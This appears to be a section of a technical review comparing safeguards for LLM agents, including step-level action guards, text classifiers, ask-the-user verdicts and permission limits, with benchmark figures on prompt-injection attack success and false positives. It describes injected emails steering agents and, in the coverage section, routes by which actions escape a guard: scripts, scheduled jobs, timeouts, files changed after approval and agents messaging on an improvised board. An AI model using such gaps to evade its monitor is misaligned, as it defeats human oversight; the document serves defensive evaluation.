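The most useful results come from tests in which the guard could stop the agent. Zheng and colleagues tested one agent, built on a Qwen3.6 model, with and without StepGuard.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, StepGuard | Tasks completed, no guard | Tasks completed, StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 66.7% |
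| AgentHarm | 22.8 (harm score) | 3.4 (harm score) | 70.9% | 52.8% |

In the headline result, StepGuard reduced mean attack success from 23.2% to 5.3%, a relative fall of 77.3%, while the share of completed tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. Both figures are averages over AgentDojo and AgentDyn. On AgentDyn alone, the share of completed tasks fell by 6.6 points, and attack success remained above 40% of its level without StepGuard. On AgentHarm, which the averages exclude, the agent completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks, which fits the estimate that StepGuard flags 31% of safe steps there.

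Some of the benefit comes from having any check at all. Without special training, the general-purpose Qwen3 model that StepGuard was developed from cut attack success on AgentDojo to 12.3% when it did the same job. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully test attackers who adapt to the guard.

*ToolSafe* compared two responses to a flagged call: ending the run, and telling the agent why the guard flagged it so that the agent could try something else. With GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded about 1% of the time under either method. But the agent completed 42.8% of its users' tasks with feedback and 20.8% when a flag ended the run.

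The guard's explanation helps the agent resist attacks, as does the second chance. In another test, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time when the agent received the guard's full analysis and 26.0% of the time when it received only the safety rating.

### A test that found little difference

The StepGuard experiments can't show how much an action check adds to a text classifier, because they didn't run a text classifier on the same live agents. *RAIL Guard* compared text and action checks using 400 scenarios and four models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the text condition, the product scored what the agent wrote and blocked its tool calls if the text failed. In the action condition, it judged the proposed tool call, including its arguments and context.

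| Check | Unsafe actions | p-value against no check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | |
| Text | 8.1% | 0.060 |
| Action | 7.7% | 0.027 |
| Action, with a chance to revise the plan | 7.1% | 0.007 |

The experiment doesn't establish that action checks are better than text checks, but it doesn't rule out a useful advantage either. Only the text result misses the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the direct comparison between the two gives p = 0.744. The published percentages fit 1,000 runs on unsafe scenarios in each condition, which would mean 81 unsafe actions with text checks and 77 with action checks. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the difference stretches from about 2 percentage points in favour of text checks to about 3 in favour of action checks.

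The average also combines opposite results across models. For Claude, the text check cut unsafe actions from 8.0% to 2.4%, while the action check cut them only to 6.8%. *RAIL Guard* attributes this to Claude's tendency to refuse in its text when it also declines to act. For the other three models, the action check did better than the text check.

The results may differ from StepGuard's because the danger came from a different source. *RAIL Guard* says its scenarios distinguish explicitly between safe and unsafe, so the text probably contained more evidence of danger than a typical injection does.

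The paper warrants caution, partly because employees of the company that makes the product wrote it. The abstract credits checking tool calls with a 33% reduction in unsafe actions, but that figure includes the effect of the revised plans, and the check alone achieved 27%. The paper also gives two incompatible ranges for task completion, 70% to 71% in the text and 34% to 38% in a caption. Both are stable across the conditions, but readers can't tell how often the agents finished their tasks.

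### Asking the user

Users know some of the facts that a guard lacks, such as whether the folder called "data" has a backup. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, therefore trained a guard with three verdicts. It executes plainly acceptable actions, refuses those that no user's permission would make acceptable, and asks when the user's intention or the action's target is unclear.

The guard reads the task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and sometimes a short profile of the user. A cautious user's profile might require confirmation before any irreversible action, while another user's might approve routine work in advance. Some test profiles contain malicious instructions to ignore a safety limit, as could happen if an attacker had tampered with the agent's stored memory.

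The model gives each verdict a probability, p_E, p_A and p_R. If refusing has the highest probability, the guard refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and executes the action if q is at or above a threshold τ. If the probabilities are 0.5 for executing, 0.3 for asking and 0.2 for refusing, q is 0.625. A personal notes app with τ = 0.5 would go ahead, while a hospital with τ = 0.8 would ask. Changing τ never turns a refusal into an action.

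This creates two kinds of error. The over-ask rate is the share of acceptable actions that the guard asks about, and the under-ask rate is the share of questionable actions that it executes without asking. DeepSeek-V3, one of the general-purpose models compared, had an over-ask rate of 3.7% but an under-ask rate above 57%. The strongest models, including Claude Opus 4.7, chose the right verdict about 70% to 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues report that their own much smaller model was more accurate, though it had the advantage of training on examples labelled under the same rules.

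About a third of the actions in their main test called for a question, which must be far more than in ordinary work. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, one in 1,000 needs a question, and the over-ask rate is 5%. In five days the user gets one necessary question and about 50 needless ones. After saying yes to the needless ones, the user may well say yes to the necessary one too. Chen and colleagues cite research on this problem, known as alarm fatigue.

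The wording of the question matters too. An agent misled by the restructuring email might ask, "Shall I update the compliance system?" The software should instead use the details in the tool call to ask whether to send an employee's home address to a website the company has never used. Even then, the user may be the wrong person to ask, because they can't give permission on behalf of a colleague whose files are in the folder.

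### Which actions does the check see?

A guard can stop only the actions that pass through it. If k is the share of harmful actions that reach the guard and R is its recall on those, then

share of harmful actions caught = k · R.

A guard that sees 60% of harmful actions and has 99% recall on those catches about 59% of all harmful actions. Benchmarks usually leave out the share of harmful actions that a guard sees. When Zheng and colleagues measured StepGuard's speed, they sent every tool call through it, an average of 4.22 per task. But a coding agent can use one call to run a script that deletes hundreds of files, and a guard that reads the command but not the script doesn't check those deletions.

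To measure coverage, a developer needs a record that doesn't depend on the guard. The file system, the mail server and the network each log what happened, and the developer can compare these logs with the guard's own. Any deletion, message or connection without a matching check is a gap in coverage. It is best to count by type of action, because even if the guard checks 98% of actions overall, the unchecked 2% could all be payments.

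Ordinary logs may not include the routes an attacker would choose, so the developer should also run harmless test actions through every available route, including scripts, scheduled jobs and other agents. A check attached only to approved tools would not have covered any of the messages on the OpenAI agents' improvised board.

Two less obvious gaps are worth testing. If the guard times out, a call may go through unchecked, as can happen when a moderation step fails. The agent may also change a file after the guard has approved running it, so a different version runs.

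### Limits that need no judgment

Permission limits restrict what an agent can do, whatever it reads or writes. They can prevent harm in several cases where the text alone gave too little evidence:

| Case | Limit | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An email tells the agent to submit an employee's address to a website | the agent can send data only to approved sites | it sends the address to the wrong person on an approved site |
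| The agent deletes the only copy of a folder | deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days | nobody notices within 30 days |
| The agent deletes a customer's account | its credentials allow it to read accounts but not delete them | it passes on what it has read |

The first limit works however convincing the email is, because the software only checks the website's address against a list. This makes permission limits the best protection against new kinds of injection, which a trained guard may fail to recognise.

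Rules for whole categories of action are also crude. Chen and colleagues object that they treat writing to a scratch file like wiping a user's home folder, and the resulting interruptions defeat the purpose of having an agent. Narrower rules help, such as allowing deletions only inside a temporary folder that the agent created. But someone has to write and update them, and staff who keep running into a limit will ask for broader access than the job needs.

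Permission limits don't stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a weapon, because writing an answer requires no special permission. A moderation classifier is still needed to catch such answers.

### Delay, privacy and false positives

The false positive rates in this table come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods.

| Check | Delay | What it reads | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
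| Text check (*RAIL Guard*) | not reported | the agent's text | 2.0% |
| Session score (Mishra and colleagues) | 73 ms per message in a chat with eight user messages, 1.7 seconds with 128 | the conversation so far | about 15% at 90% recall |
| Action check (StepGuard) | 600 ms per call | the request, the tools, the history and the proposed call | about 6% of safe steps after injections, 31% on AgentHarm |
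| Action check (*RAIL Guard*) | not reported | the proposed call, its context and the agent's reasoning | 2.2% |
| Question to the user | as long as the user takes | the same as an action check | 3.7% for DeepSeek-V3, which often failed to ask |
| Permission limit | usually negligible | the tool call's destination or type | depends on the rules |

The network that Mishra and colleagues present as a fast alternative to guard models takes only 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-message chat, but calculating the three signals takes 73 milliseconds per message. Llama Guard 3 processed a whole eight-message transcript in 84 milliseconds. The signals also take longer to calculate as the chat grows, because the software recalculates them from the beginning.

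StepGuard's checks add about 2.5 seconds to an AgentDojo task, or 7% of the total time. People who have left an agent to work on its own probably won't notice the delay, though they might if they were waiting for each step.

Session scoring raises the hardest privacy questions because it needs a record that lasts as long as the conversation. The disclosure signal is a particular concern because, to calculate it, the software keeps a list of people and the sensitive facts that have come up about each, which a data thief would want. An action check may read private emails and files in the agent's history, but StepGuard is small enough for a company to run on its own servers, so the data needn't go to another provider.

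Each extra check can also add false positives. If either the text check or the action check in *RAIL Guard* could block a call, together they would block between 2.2% and 4.2% of the safe scenarios, depending on how often they wrongly block the same ones. Errors also accumulate over the steps of a long run.

Developers can limit the delay and the false positives by setting permissions first and using an action check only for calls that send, spend, delete or change something. If one call in four does any of these, StepGuard's delay falls from 2.5 seconds per task to about 0.6 seconds. A session score is too unreliable to block anything by itself, but a high score could lower the threshold for asking the user.
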